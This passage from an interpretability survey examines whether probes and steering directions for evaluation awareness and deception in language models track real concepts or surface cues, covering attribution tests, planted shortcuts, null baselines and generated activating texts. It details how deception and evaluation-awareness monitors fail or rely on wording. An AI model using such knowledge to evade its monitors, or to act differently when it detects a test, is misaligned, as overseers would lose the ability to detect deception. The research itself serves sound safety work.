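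Published results on this trend conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the measure rises predictably with model size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found trends within model families that were uneven or went in the opposite direction. Both published correlations lie within the range that Noël obtained by changing the descriptions. The choice of prompt could therefore produce such a disagreement, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the two studies mostly used different models.

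To find out how to make the comparison more reliable, Noël used a formula from the theory of educational and psychological tests. With k pairs of descriptions and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is:

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' long-run averages, σ²ₘw measures how much the descriptions change which models score higher, σ²ₘᵢ measures the same for test items, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. For the Qwen2.5 models, σ²ₘw was 13 times as large as σ²ₘᵢ. Reliability with one pair of descriptions was 0.018, while a common standard is 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.54. Noël used a slightly different calculation for all three families and got a reliability of 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2.

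The descriptions differ in meaning as well as wording. Being watched by an oversight team is a different situation from answering a benchmark, and a private chat differs from an agent's work in more than lacking a test. Some of the 68 degrees may therefore reflect these differences. Comparing several paraphrases of each description would show how much of the angle is due to phrasing alone.

### A test set that a word count can solve

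Noël's other main check is of the texts researchers use to score these directions. They usually use a set of 400 texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled as testing or deployment. The testing texts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment texts are real user requests.

A classifier that only counted words, with 725 features and no language model, separated testing text from deployment text with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment. Any direction that responds to this difference in form will score well, regardless of what the direction is called.

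Noël then built directions that should contain no information about evaluation. Manek's published directions came from 204 questions, each with two versions that differ in the answer letter. Noël kept the questions and the rest of the method but gave each difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i. Random signs tend to cancel whatever the answers have in common. These directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores in eight comparisons across four models and two prompt formats. One reason is that the measure counts an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7 and then picks the best layer, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. Three of the four published scores exceeded the random-sign average by two standard deviations under one of the prompt formats,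 but none did under both.

These results show that a high score on this test set is weak evidence that the published directions contain anything about evaluation, though they may. The set is still in use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) trained and tested a probe on it, after balancing which answer letter was correct in each class. That stops the probe from using the letter, but the texts still differ in form between classes.

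### What "the direction for a concept" leaves out

Noël's results suggest that the vector found for evaluation awareness depends heavily on the prompts, so a model may not contain a single such vector that any sensible method would find. Vectors for other concepts also vary with the prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from the same data but different prompt templates had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. None of the seven templates consistently produced better steering than the others, so vectors that point in quite different directions can have similar effects when added to a model, and a low cosine alone doesn't prove that two vectors represent different concepts.

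The concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues derived from stories changed much less when the prompt format changed. Their stories vary in plot, genre and language, which averages out many incidental differences in wording, whereas Noël used one pair of descriptions around every task. Some concepts were more sensitive to format than others. For each of three models, Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 5 percent of concepts (about 52) whose vectors changed most, and 25 concepts were on all three lists.

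A masking result for a direction built from one pair of descriptions may therefore not hold for a direction built from another pair. Repeating the masking with several such directions would show which responses they share. A label such as "monitored trial minus private chat, layer 20, averaged over tokens" is clumsier than "evaluation awareness", but it describes what the researcher compared.

### The same words in a different context

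The two-by-two design changes the form of a text. Researchers can also keep the scored words identical and change only the context. In the deception pairs, for example, the same unfinished fact follows either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The words of the fact can't explain a difference between the two scores, so the difference has to come from the system prompt, through attention.

This rules out cues in the scored text, but not cues in the context. A later token's activation may carry a trace of the word "deceptive" from the instruction, and a probe could learn to detect that trace. Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on two other datasets. In AI Liar, the question and answer stay the same, and the system prompt describes a situation that makes the answer honest or deceptive. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. In Roleplaying, the scenario and question stay the same and the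 answer changes, and the best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706.

The result for AI Liar shows that the probes work on more than one pair of instructions. But they worked far better when the difference lay in the context, as it did in training. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this explains the gap. So a probe trained on same-words pairs may mostly detect what kind of instruction came before the answer.

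In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the instructions. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance, and the facts only 2.5 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the system prompts explained 71.0 percent.

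They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, since changing the facts changes only the content. But changing a system prompt alters its phrasing as well as the intent it describes, so this result cannot show which of the two the probes detect. Another of their experiments gives better support. They built probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and evasion, and wrote a test set for each type. The matching probe was among the best three on 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with about three expected by chance.

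Their standard probe also made mistakes that are hard to explain if it detects deceptive intent. It often flagged harmless fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged to protect the company's reputation.

A formula in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows when an instruction label can stand in for a lie label. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d_honest under one and d_deceptive under the other, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at this rate:

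agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Suppose the model lies 5 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 60 percent under the deceptive one. The label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied then agree 77.5 percent of the time, and the remaining cases can show which label a probe matches. If the model always obeys, the labels always agree, and no amount of such data can separate them.

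Some training data are built the opposite way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes DolusChat, in which a truthful and a dishonest reply follow the same system prompt and user message, so only the words of the reply can reveal the label. Training a probe on one kind of data and testing it on the other would show whether it depends on cues found in only one of them.

### The case for matched prompts

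The best argument for evaluation-awareness probes comes from directions built without benchmark items. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues devised. The two prompts in each pair match in topic, style and length, but one contains a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Heidari and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt at the last token, then tested this direction on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real chats.

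The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models tested, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The direction therefore carried over to benchmark prompts, though it had been fitted only to short statements about the user. Adding the direction to the activations also made some models more likely to mention being tested, by up to about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

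Because the 16 training pairs are matched, the direction is unlikely to reflect a multiple-choice layout or a difference in topic between the two sides. Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are therefore unlikely to dominate it, but they acknowledge that the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length. Even when the training pairs are matched, a direction can respond to a feature that was the same on both sides. If a model associates "AI evaluator" with formal scenarios and strict instructions, a prompt with those features may get a high score because of its style. Matching the test prompts as well would remove this possibility.

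The results also vary in ways that a general detector's should not. In the middle layers of Nemotron-49B, averaging the scores over tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, so the direction separated the groups, but with the opposite sign to the one calibrated on two other benchmarks. Matching also doesn't solve the problem of descriptions, because "real user" and "AI evaluator" are only one of many possible pairs.

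In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested how well a direction from the work of Hua and colleagues predicts whether a model takes a prompt for an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark such prompts by putting the symbol § in its answer, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They built the direction from the model before this training and used it to score the trained model's activations from just before it began to reason. The direction predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.48 on WildChat, 0.49 and 0.44 on two sets about evaluation awareness, and 0.93 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark.

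The first word of the prompt explains the high figure. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the model's reasoning, the direction's AUROC on BBH fell to 0.43. Yet adding the direction to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5 to 41 percent. As with the features in the previous section, a direction can change a model's behaviour without detecting a state.

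The symbol is an imperfect label because it comes from one specially trained model and followed cues of exam questions much more than cues about a request's purpose. But it did not depend on layout alone. The model produced it for 99.7 percent of MMLU questions, and for only 0.1 percent of the same questions, with the same lettered options, when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation.

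The same comparison would be a good test for a probe. A researcher could keep the benchmark question and its layout the same and change only whether the system prompt says the interaction is or is not an evaluation. Both versions can contain the word "evaluation", so neither the word nor the layout could by itself explain a difference in the probe's score.

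## Checking attributions against planted answers and random baselines

Researchers usually test attribution methods by masking the highest-ranked words, but Pham and colleagues showed that this test favours methods that hide words in the same way. To judge whether masking attribution is reliable, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer or know there is nothing to find.

### A planted word that determines the label

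Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a known answer in the training data. They started with short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the examples, inserted a token that appeared nowhere else, and labelled each copy 0 if the token was "#0" and 1 if it was "#1", regardless of the text. These copies made the training set 20 percent larger.

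Classifiers trained on the mixture were right on at least 99.7 percent of new texts with a planted shortcut, compared with 50 percent for classifiers trained on the original data, so only the planted tokens could explain the difference. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less.

There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" sets the label by itself.
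- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" counts only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first sets the label.

The researchers then tested whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens highest. Gradient length measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's embedding, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. LIME, the method closest to masking attribution, hides random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, averaged over the three data sets. The scores for integrated gradients are from its best baseline, and those for LIME are from 3,000 masked versions of each text. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

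| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gradient length was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A method that reliably found a single token didn't always find two. Gradient times input always found the single token in the LSTM, but on full film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method found one token and ranked the other far down. On toxic comments, someone using gradient length with the LSTM would have had to go through 26 tokens on average to find both.

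The choice of mask mattered for LIME. In BERT, an "unknown word" symbol usually worked better than the mask symbol, and deleting words was worst on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the classification task included the "unknown word" symbol but not the mask symbol. If so, an unfamiliar mask can lead to a wrong attribution even when the correct attribution is simple.

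The accuracy checks don't show whether the classifiers needed both tokens of a pair. Every test text with a two-token shortcut contained both, so a classifier that followed only the first would also have been right every time. To discourage classifiers from relying on one token, the researchers added single tokens to some ordinary training examples without changing the label. Testing the classifiers on texts with only one of the tokens would show whether this worked.

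Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider planting shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review. They add that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one, so the test only shows whether a method can find shortcuts of a known kind.

### Planting a cue in the texts behind a direction

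The same test takes less compute for a learned direction, because the researcher can recompute the direction without retraining the language model. The cue should be a word the model was trained on, since an invented token would have no trained embedding. For example, we could add the sentence "A copper kettle stood on the table" to some of the deceptive stories.

Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of deceptive and honest stories that contain the cue, and let δ be the average change it makes to a story's activation. The difference in means then becomes:

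v′ = v + (p₊ − p₋)δ

If the cue changes new texts by the same δ, removing it should lower their scores by:

a(cue) = v′ · δ = v · δ + (p₊ − p₋)‖δ‖²

Suppose v · δ is 0.1 and δ has a length of 2. If half of the deceptive stories and none of the honest ones contain the kettle, the attribution should be 0.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.1. If only a quarter of the deceptive stories contain it, the attribution should be 1.1. If the kettle is equally common in deceptive and honest stories, its effect on the direction cancels out and the attribution should be 0.1.

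The researcher can measure δ by comparing stories with and without the kettle sentence, all of which are ordinary text, and then try different masks. If replacing the kettle sentence with padding tokens lowers the score by 1.5 even when the kettle is equally common on both sides, the mask causes most of that drop.

The results for two-token shortcuts suggest that a single conspicuous word is an easy case. For the concept vectors from stories, it is harder to tell whether many weak cues could keep the direction nearly the same after 60 strong ones are masked. We could test this by taking two groups of stories that don't differ in concept and making several hundred ordinary words slightly more common in one group. The direction between the groups would then reflect only vocabulary. If the direction recomputed after masking the 60 strongest words still had a cosine of 0.95 with the original,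 a high cosine in the real experiment would not be evidence of a concept.

Attributions should also be compared with simpler tests. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, used training data in which the word "the" and a grammatical feature, such as an adjective, both predicted the label. They trained five classifiers that relied on "the" to different degrees, then used ten new texts to predict which of two classifiers would do better when the two cues pointed to opposite labels. Counting correct answers on the ten texts gave the right order 90 to 95 percent of the time. LIME attributions did 0.4 to 3.6 points better, and integrated gradients did about 2 points worse. Using attributions also required knowing which words to examine. For a learned direction, ten texts that contain the word without the concept, or the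 concept without the word, may be almost as informative as a much larger set of attributions.

### Removing words and training again

An older approach tries to avoid the effects of unfamiliar input by retraining the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with an average colour, and trained a new classifier on the altered images. If the method had found important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after removing random ones.

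The ROAR (remove and retrain) comparison with randomly chosen pixels shows why retraining matters. The original classifier was right on 76.7 percent of normal images. With a random 90 percent of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original classifier's drop therefore didn't come from missing information. The three basic attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients, did no better than random selection.

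Text can express the same thing more than once. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier can still classify the review as positive. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the attributions after each round of masking and retraining. If the new classifier relies on "liked", the next round should mask it. In an artificial problem with four interchangeable cues, this recursive version of ROAR gave the correct result, while ordinary ROAR did not.

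They summarise the result by comparing curves of performance against the share of tokens masked:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

A value of zero means that a method did no better than random masking. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients had a faithfulness of 57 percent for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, but −14 percent for an LSTM. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients were the best method on film reviews and the worst on three sets of artificial reasoning questions. No method was best in every test, as was also the case with planted shortcuts.

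Retraining can also let the classifier learn a new cue from the masking. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. The new classifier can learn this, and its accuracy may rise. The uneven fillers in the concept-vector experiment could have had a similar effect. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an attribution method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

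The main objection is that the attributions describe the original model, but the test measures the retrained one. Suppose a classifier uses only "sorry", although "my fault" would work equally well. A correct attribution gives all the credit to "sorry". After "sorry" is removed, a new classifier learns to use "my fault" and its accuracy stays high, so the correct attribution appears to have failed. The recursive version solves this by explaining the new classifier too, but this takes the test even further from the original classifier.

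Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model, and Madsen and colleagues say their own test evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR mainly shows how well a method finds the data set's key features. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a new model can reach depends on how much label information remains in the data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds that this leftover information causes ROAR to underestimate good explanations.

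Recomputing a direction from masked stories has the same limit, but masking recursively could improve that experiment. After masking the first 60 marker words, the researcher could find the next 60 in the masked stories and continue until word counts no longer separate the two sides. A direction that still separated new stories after that would be much better evidence of a concept, if the stories were still readable.

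### Deletion tests in 2025 and 2026

Retraining a large language model for every test is impractical, so ROAR is now rarely used. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) kept the recursive procedure but replaced the repeated retraining with one round of training on masked text. Work on large models mostly uses plain deletion tests. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaced whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the probability of the model's output fell. On two sets of questions, its method beat the alternatives in all 40 comparisons run on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Those wins may partly depend on how the models react to rows of end-of-text tokens, which they rarely see in the middle of a prompt.

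Recent corrections make deletion scores easier to compare. Edin and colleagues, whose toy models showed that the possible scores depend on how a model combines its inputs, found the same in real classifiers. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible average fall was about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. They therefore rescale each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

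Suppose masking lowers the scores of two directions by 0.25 on average. If the possible range is 0.05 to 0.30 for the first direction and 0.05 to 0.80 for the second, the normalised scores are 0.80 and 0.27. Finding the exact range requires trying every order of masking, but Edin and colleagues show that a search through the most promising orders usually comes close. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations. It rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model, so a researcher comparing methods on a single direction probably doesn't need it.

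To keep the same share of the text visible for every method, Huang and Chan treat each word's attribution as its chance of staying in the text and raise it to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the attribution of token i, scaled between 0 and 1. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

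Neither correction makes up for a model's lack of training on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of changing the input. It also requires the changes to be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. By this standard, gradient methods usually fail the first requirement and masking methods usually fail the second.

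*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls deletion tests unreliable for large language models. A model may answer from memory, in which case masking a relevant fact doesn't change the answer, or it may refuse to respond to unnatural text. Both problems could affect learned directions. For example, a direction related to harm or refusal might score high on masked text because the model is about to decline a garbled request.

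### Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks

Another check is to run the whole analysis on something that cannot contain the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance.

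The paper argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Among the cases it cites are attribution maps that still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights, and SAEs that find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Its remedy is to repeat the analysis on B null cases, such as untrained networks, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1)

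With 20 null cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

One experiment used probes on BERT's activations to detect positive or negative sentiment in 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT. Probes can succeed on an untrained network because it still gives each word its own vector, and averaged word vectors can reveal a lot about a text, as Barenholtz found for emotions.

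A second experiment randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Random layers on trained embeddings are the most informative baseline for a learned direction, because they show how much the trained layers add to the words. A direction that does no better than this baseline may still be a good detector, but of something that can be detected from the words alone.

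| Null case | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Would any direction give this result? |
| Direction from shuffled labels | Could the method find this in texts with no consistent difference? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the words? |
| Fully untrained network | Does the result depend on training at all? |

Random directions are often too weak a baseline. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the high-variance ones. Shuffling the labels before taking the difference in means avoids this problem. If Σ is the covariance of the activations and the groups have n₊ and n₋ texts, directions from shuffled labels have a covariance of about (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)Σ, so they tend to follow the directions in which the activations vary most. They are also short, so the researcher should scale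 them to the length of the real direction. For paired stories, it is better to swap labels at random within pairs, as Noël did with random signs for evaluation awareness.

The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this works only if the direction stays fixed. For a rotation R, v · (Rh) = (Rᵀv) · h, so rotating the activations is the same as choosing a random direction. If the researcher recomputes the difference in means afterwards, the direction rotates too. Then (Rv) · (Rh) = v · h, so the scores don't change and can't serve as a random baseline.

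Another way to test a masking result is to apply the marker mask to 100 directions fitted to shuffled labels. This compares the real direction with other directions, while a control mask compares the marker words with other words. If the scores of four shuffled-label directions fall at least as much as the real direction's score, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. The real direction's fall should be compared with each of the 100 falls, not with their average, because about half of them will be negative.

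The null cases also have to go through any selection that the real cases went through, and the single random direction in the drug-dose comparison did not. A researcher who tests 1,036 concept vectors at the 5 percent level should expect about 52 to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such a test as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a real result equally well. A detector of the word "apologised" and a detector of people admitting fault would both easily beat random directions. The paper's example is a system with two internal parts, either of which can produce the output alone. Checking only the normal output cannot show whether the system uses one part or both, but changing each part separately can.

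### Comparing token scores with typical words

Researchers can also compare an attribution with another attribution or with a list of words they suspect matter. Popovič and Färber (2026) did this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* for probes that identify how two things in a sentence are related, such as a bridge that crosses a river. The probes use the output of the model's attention heads just before the model writes the second name.

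Their attribution needs no masking. At any position, the output of an attention head is a sum of contributions from the tokens up to that point. Because the probe is linear, its score splits into one part per token:

TokenScore(j) = w · Δ(j)

Here Δ(j) is token j's contribution through the attention heads, and w is the probe's weights for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations.

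Popovič and Färber had noticed high scores both for "crosses", which expresses the relation, and for "bridge", which only tends to appear with it. To test how much the probes relied on such cues, they used TF-IDF to measure how typical each token was of the predicted relation, then compared this with the token scores. Across four models, the average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.095 to 0.115. Tokens typical of the relation received 47.5 to 49.1 percent of the positive token score. The two measures agreed strongly in 5.3 to 7.7 percent of the probes' mistakes. The researchers conclude that lexical cues may contribute to the probes' decisions but are not their main basis.

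Weak agreement could mean that the probes respond to the relation and not to its typical words, or that one of the measures is wrong. The lists of typical words came from only five examples per relation, so they probably missed many real cues and included some accidental ones. TokenScore can also credit the wrong token. The activation at "river" may already contain information from "crosses" when an attention head uses it, and TokenScore then credits "river".

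A probe can also rely heavily on one word when the rank correlation is low. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, and a keyword ranks first on both measures while the other 49 tokens are in unrelated orders. The rank correlation would be about 0.06, even if the keyword provided 90 percent of the probe's score. The count of strongly aligned mistakes would also omit this case, because it requires a correlation of at least 0.30.

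The share of the score on typical tokens is better evidence, since it would be at least 90 percent in this example. An average of about 49 percent suggests that most decisions don't depend on one typical word. It would still show some reliance on typical words if they made up 30 percent of the tokens, because they would be receiving more than their share of the score, but not if they made up half. The probes were also more precise for relations whose example sentences used similar words, which is some evidence that they rely on lexical cues.

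Madsen and colleagues object to this kind of comparison in general. Earlier studies had judged attention weights by whether they correlated with gradients or leave-one-out attributions, but none of these methods is guaranteed to be right, so whether they agree doesn't show which to trust. A researcher could test TokenScore by training the probe on sentences with a planted word. If TokenScore then gave the credit to the tokens after that word, the weak correlation would be little evidence of whether the probe relies on words.

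## Looking for other texts that activate the direction, and removing the direction

Masking can only show how a direction responds to things that occur in the masked texts. If a direction found from stories about apologies also responds to song titles, masking words in those stories won't reveal this, but searching for other texts that score high on the direction might. To test whether the model uses the direction at all, one can remove it from the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

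### The same neuron in different datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about searching for high-scoring texts. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and listed the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the pattern in these sentences depended on the dataset. The top questions from the website Quora asked what songs mean. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

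Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top tens for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of the random selections. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. A clear pattern among the top texts is weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning, because random directions produce such patterns about as often as neurons do.

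Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences are similar. The ten sentences furthest along any direction then tend to share a feature, but which feature they share depends on the region.

Some relationships between words and neurons held across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9 percent showed it in all four datasets. By chance, 1.7 percent would show it in one dataset and almost none in all four.

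This is an old result about a small model, and it is based on only one activation per sentence. The advice to test an interpretation on several datasets still applies, including to masking. If masking "sorry" lowers a direction's score in stories, the researcher should repeat the test on chats and web pages.

### Training a model to write activating texts

Even a large collection may contain no text that strongly activates a given direction. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, described a language model that writes such texts to order. It takes a direction v and produces a short text x. The model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, then processes the text, and the score is the highest cosine at any token in layer 42:

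s(v, x) = max cos(v, hₜ(x)), taken over all tokens t

The generator starts as a copy of the model under study. To give it a direction, the researchers add v to the activation of a placeholder token in its prompt, scaled to the length of that activation. They then train the generator in two stages:

1. It learns from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions are activations from web pages, paired with the text that produced them. The other half are SAE directions, paired with the web text that activates them most.
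2. It writes eight texts for each direction, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the highest cosine over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length.

Nobody has to label or describe the directions, so the researchers can train on any direction they can compute.

The comparison between the generator and a search through 10 million tokens of web text used 486 activations from pages outside the training data. The table shows average cosines, calculated after subtracting the model's mean activation.

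| Text | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| Best match in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.57 |
| One generated text | 0.76 |
| Best of 8 generated texts | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 generated texts | 0.85 |

Doubling the amount of web text raised the search result by 0.025. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not extrapolate, but if that rate continued, the search would need nearly two billion tokens to match a single generated text. The generator had trained only on English web text, and its advantage was smaller on unfamiliar material. It did better than a search of 10 million tokens from the target's own domain in 12 of 21 domains (other languages, programming languages and areas of mathematics) and worse in seven, including Hindi and Thai.

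The researchers also tested 512 features from an SAE that they had not used in training. The best of eight texts activated the feature 89 percent of the time. This rate was 62 percent for the rarest quarter of the features and at least 97 percent for each of the other quarters. With a more fine-grained SAE of two million features, the rate for held-out features was only about 46 percent, even though the generator had trained on other features from that SAE.

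The generator failed on 29 percent of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of features about topics. A direction that responds to the layout of a multiple-choice test could therefore be a hard case for this method, as it is for masking.

Anyone with access to the model under study can check a generated text by running the model on it and computing the score, which doesn't depend on how the text was generated. Methods that train a model to describe a direction in words are harder to check, because someone has to judge whether the description is right, and it may come from the describing model's own knowledge.

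### What a high score leaves open

Running the model on a text can confirm that the text activates a direction, but not which property of the text is responsible. One target activation came from a news article, at a point where a researcher was describing how milk differs between mothers. The four best generated texts had cosines of 0.87 to 0.88 with that activation. They kept the variation between mothers and much of the phrasing, but were all about bacteria in mothers' guts instead of milk. So a text can come close to an activation and still differ from the original in an important part of its meaning.

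De Schamphelaere and colleagues also built difference-in-means directions for 334 known concepts. They gave a language model eight generated texts for a direction and had it choose the direction's concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent when they gave it eight passages from the web search. This is good evidence that the texts reveal the general subject of a direction. But the test can't distinguish a detector of apologies from a detector of the word "sorry", because the texts for both would probably contain apologies with that word. A researcher could prevent the generator from using "sorry" and check whether it still finds texts with a high score.

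The generated texts also tend to be too similar. When a language model used them to write a description of an SAE feature, the description covered only 38 percent of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for a description based on web passages. Part of this gap may arise because the held-out passages also came from the web and the model was given about twice as much web text as generated text. But the training objective also rewards the most strongly activating text, not variety. If a direction responds to both apologies and song titles, all eight texts could be about apologies.

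As with masked text, a high score on a strange text may be weak evidence of what the direction detects in ordinary writing. If the highest-scoring text for a deception direction were a string of broken sentences about masks and mirrors, the researcher would have to write normal sentences about masks and mirrors and check whether they also score high.

So far, the generated texts are mostly fluent. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, assigned them slightly higher probabilities than the passages that produced the target activations. By contrast, one method that searches for a high score by swapping tokens produced strings about as improbable as random ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that further training could push their generator towards degenerate text. About 31 percent of the time, the best of eight generated texts activated an SAE feature more strongly than anything in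 the 10 million tokens of web text. Such a text shows what happens at activation levels that ordinary text rarely reaches, but most scores a detector produces in use are moderate.

Testing predictions on ordinary text helps with this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and describe what activates them. Texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Using the descriptions, a language model could also distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The first result shows that the described property is enough to activate the neuron, and the second shows that the description also works on text that wasn't written to fit it. Looking for texts that fit a description but don't activate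 the neuron would test the description further, much as Gemini's counterexamples tested the reasoning features.

### What activates a direction and what it contributes

We could know every text that activates a direction and still not know what the model does with it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small additions to a model's weights whose triggers and effects differ by design. Each addition has a read vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a write vector, which it then adds to the residual stream. In one example, a mention of Norway makes the model produce the words "rage, hate, destroy".

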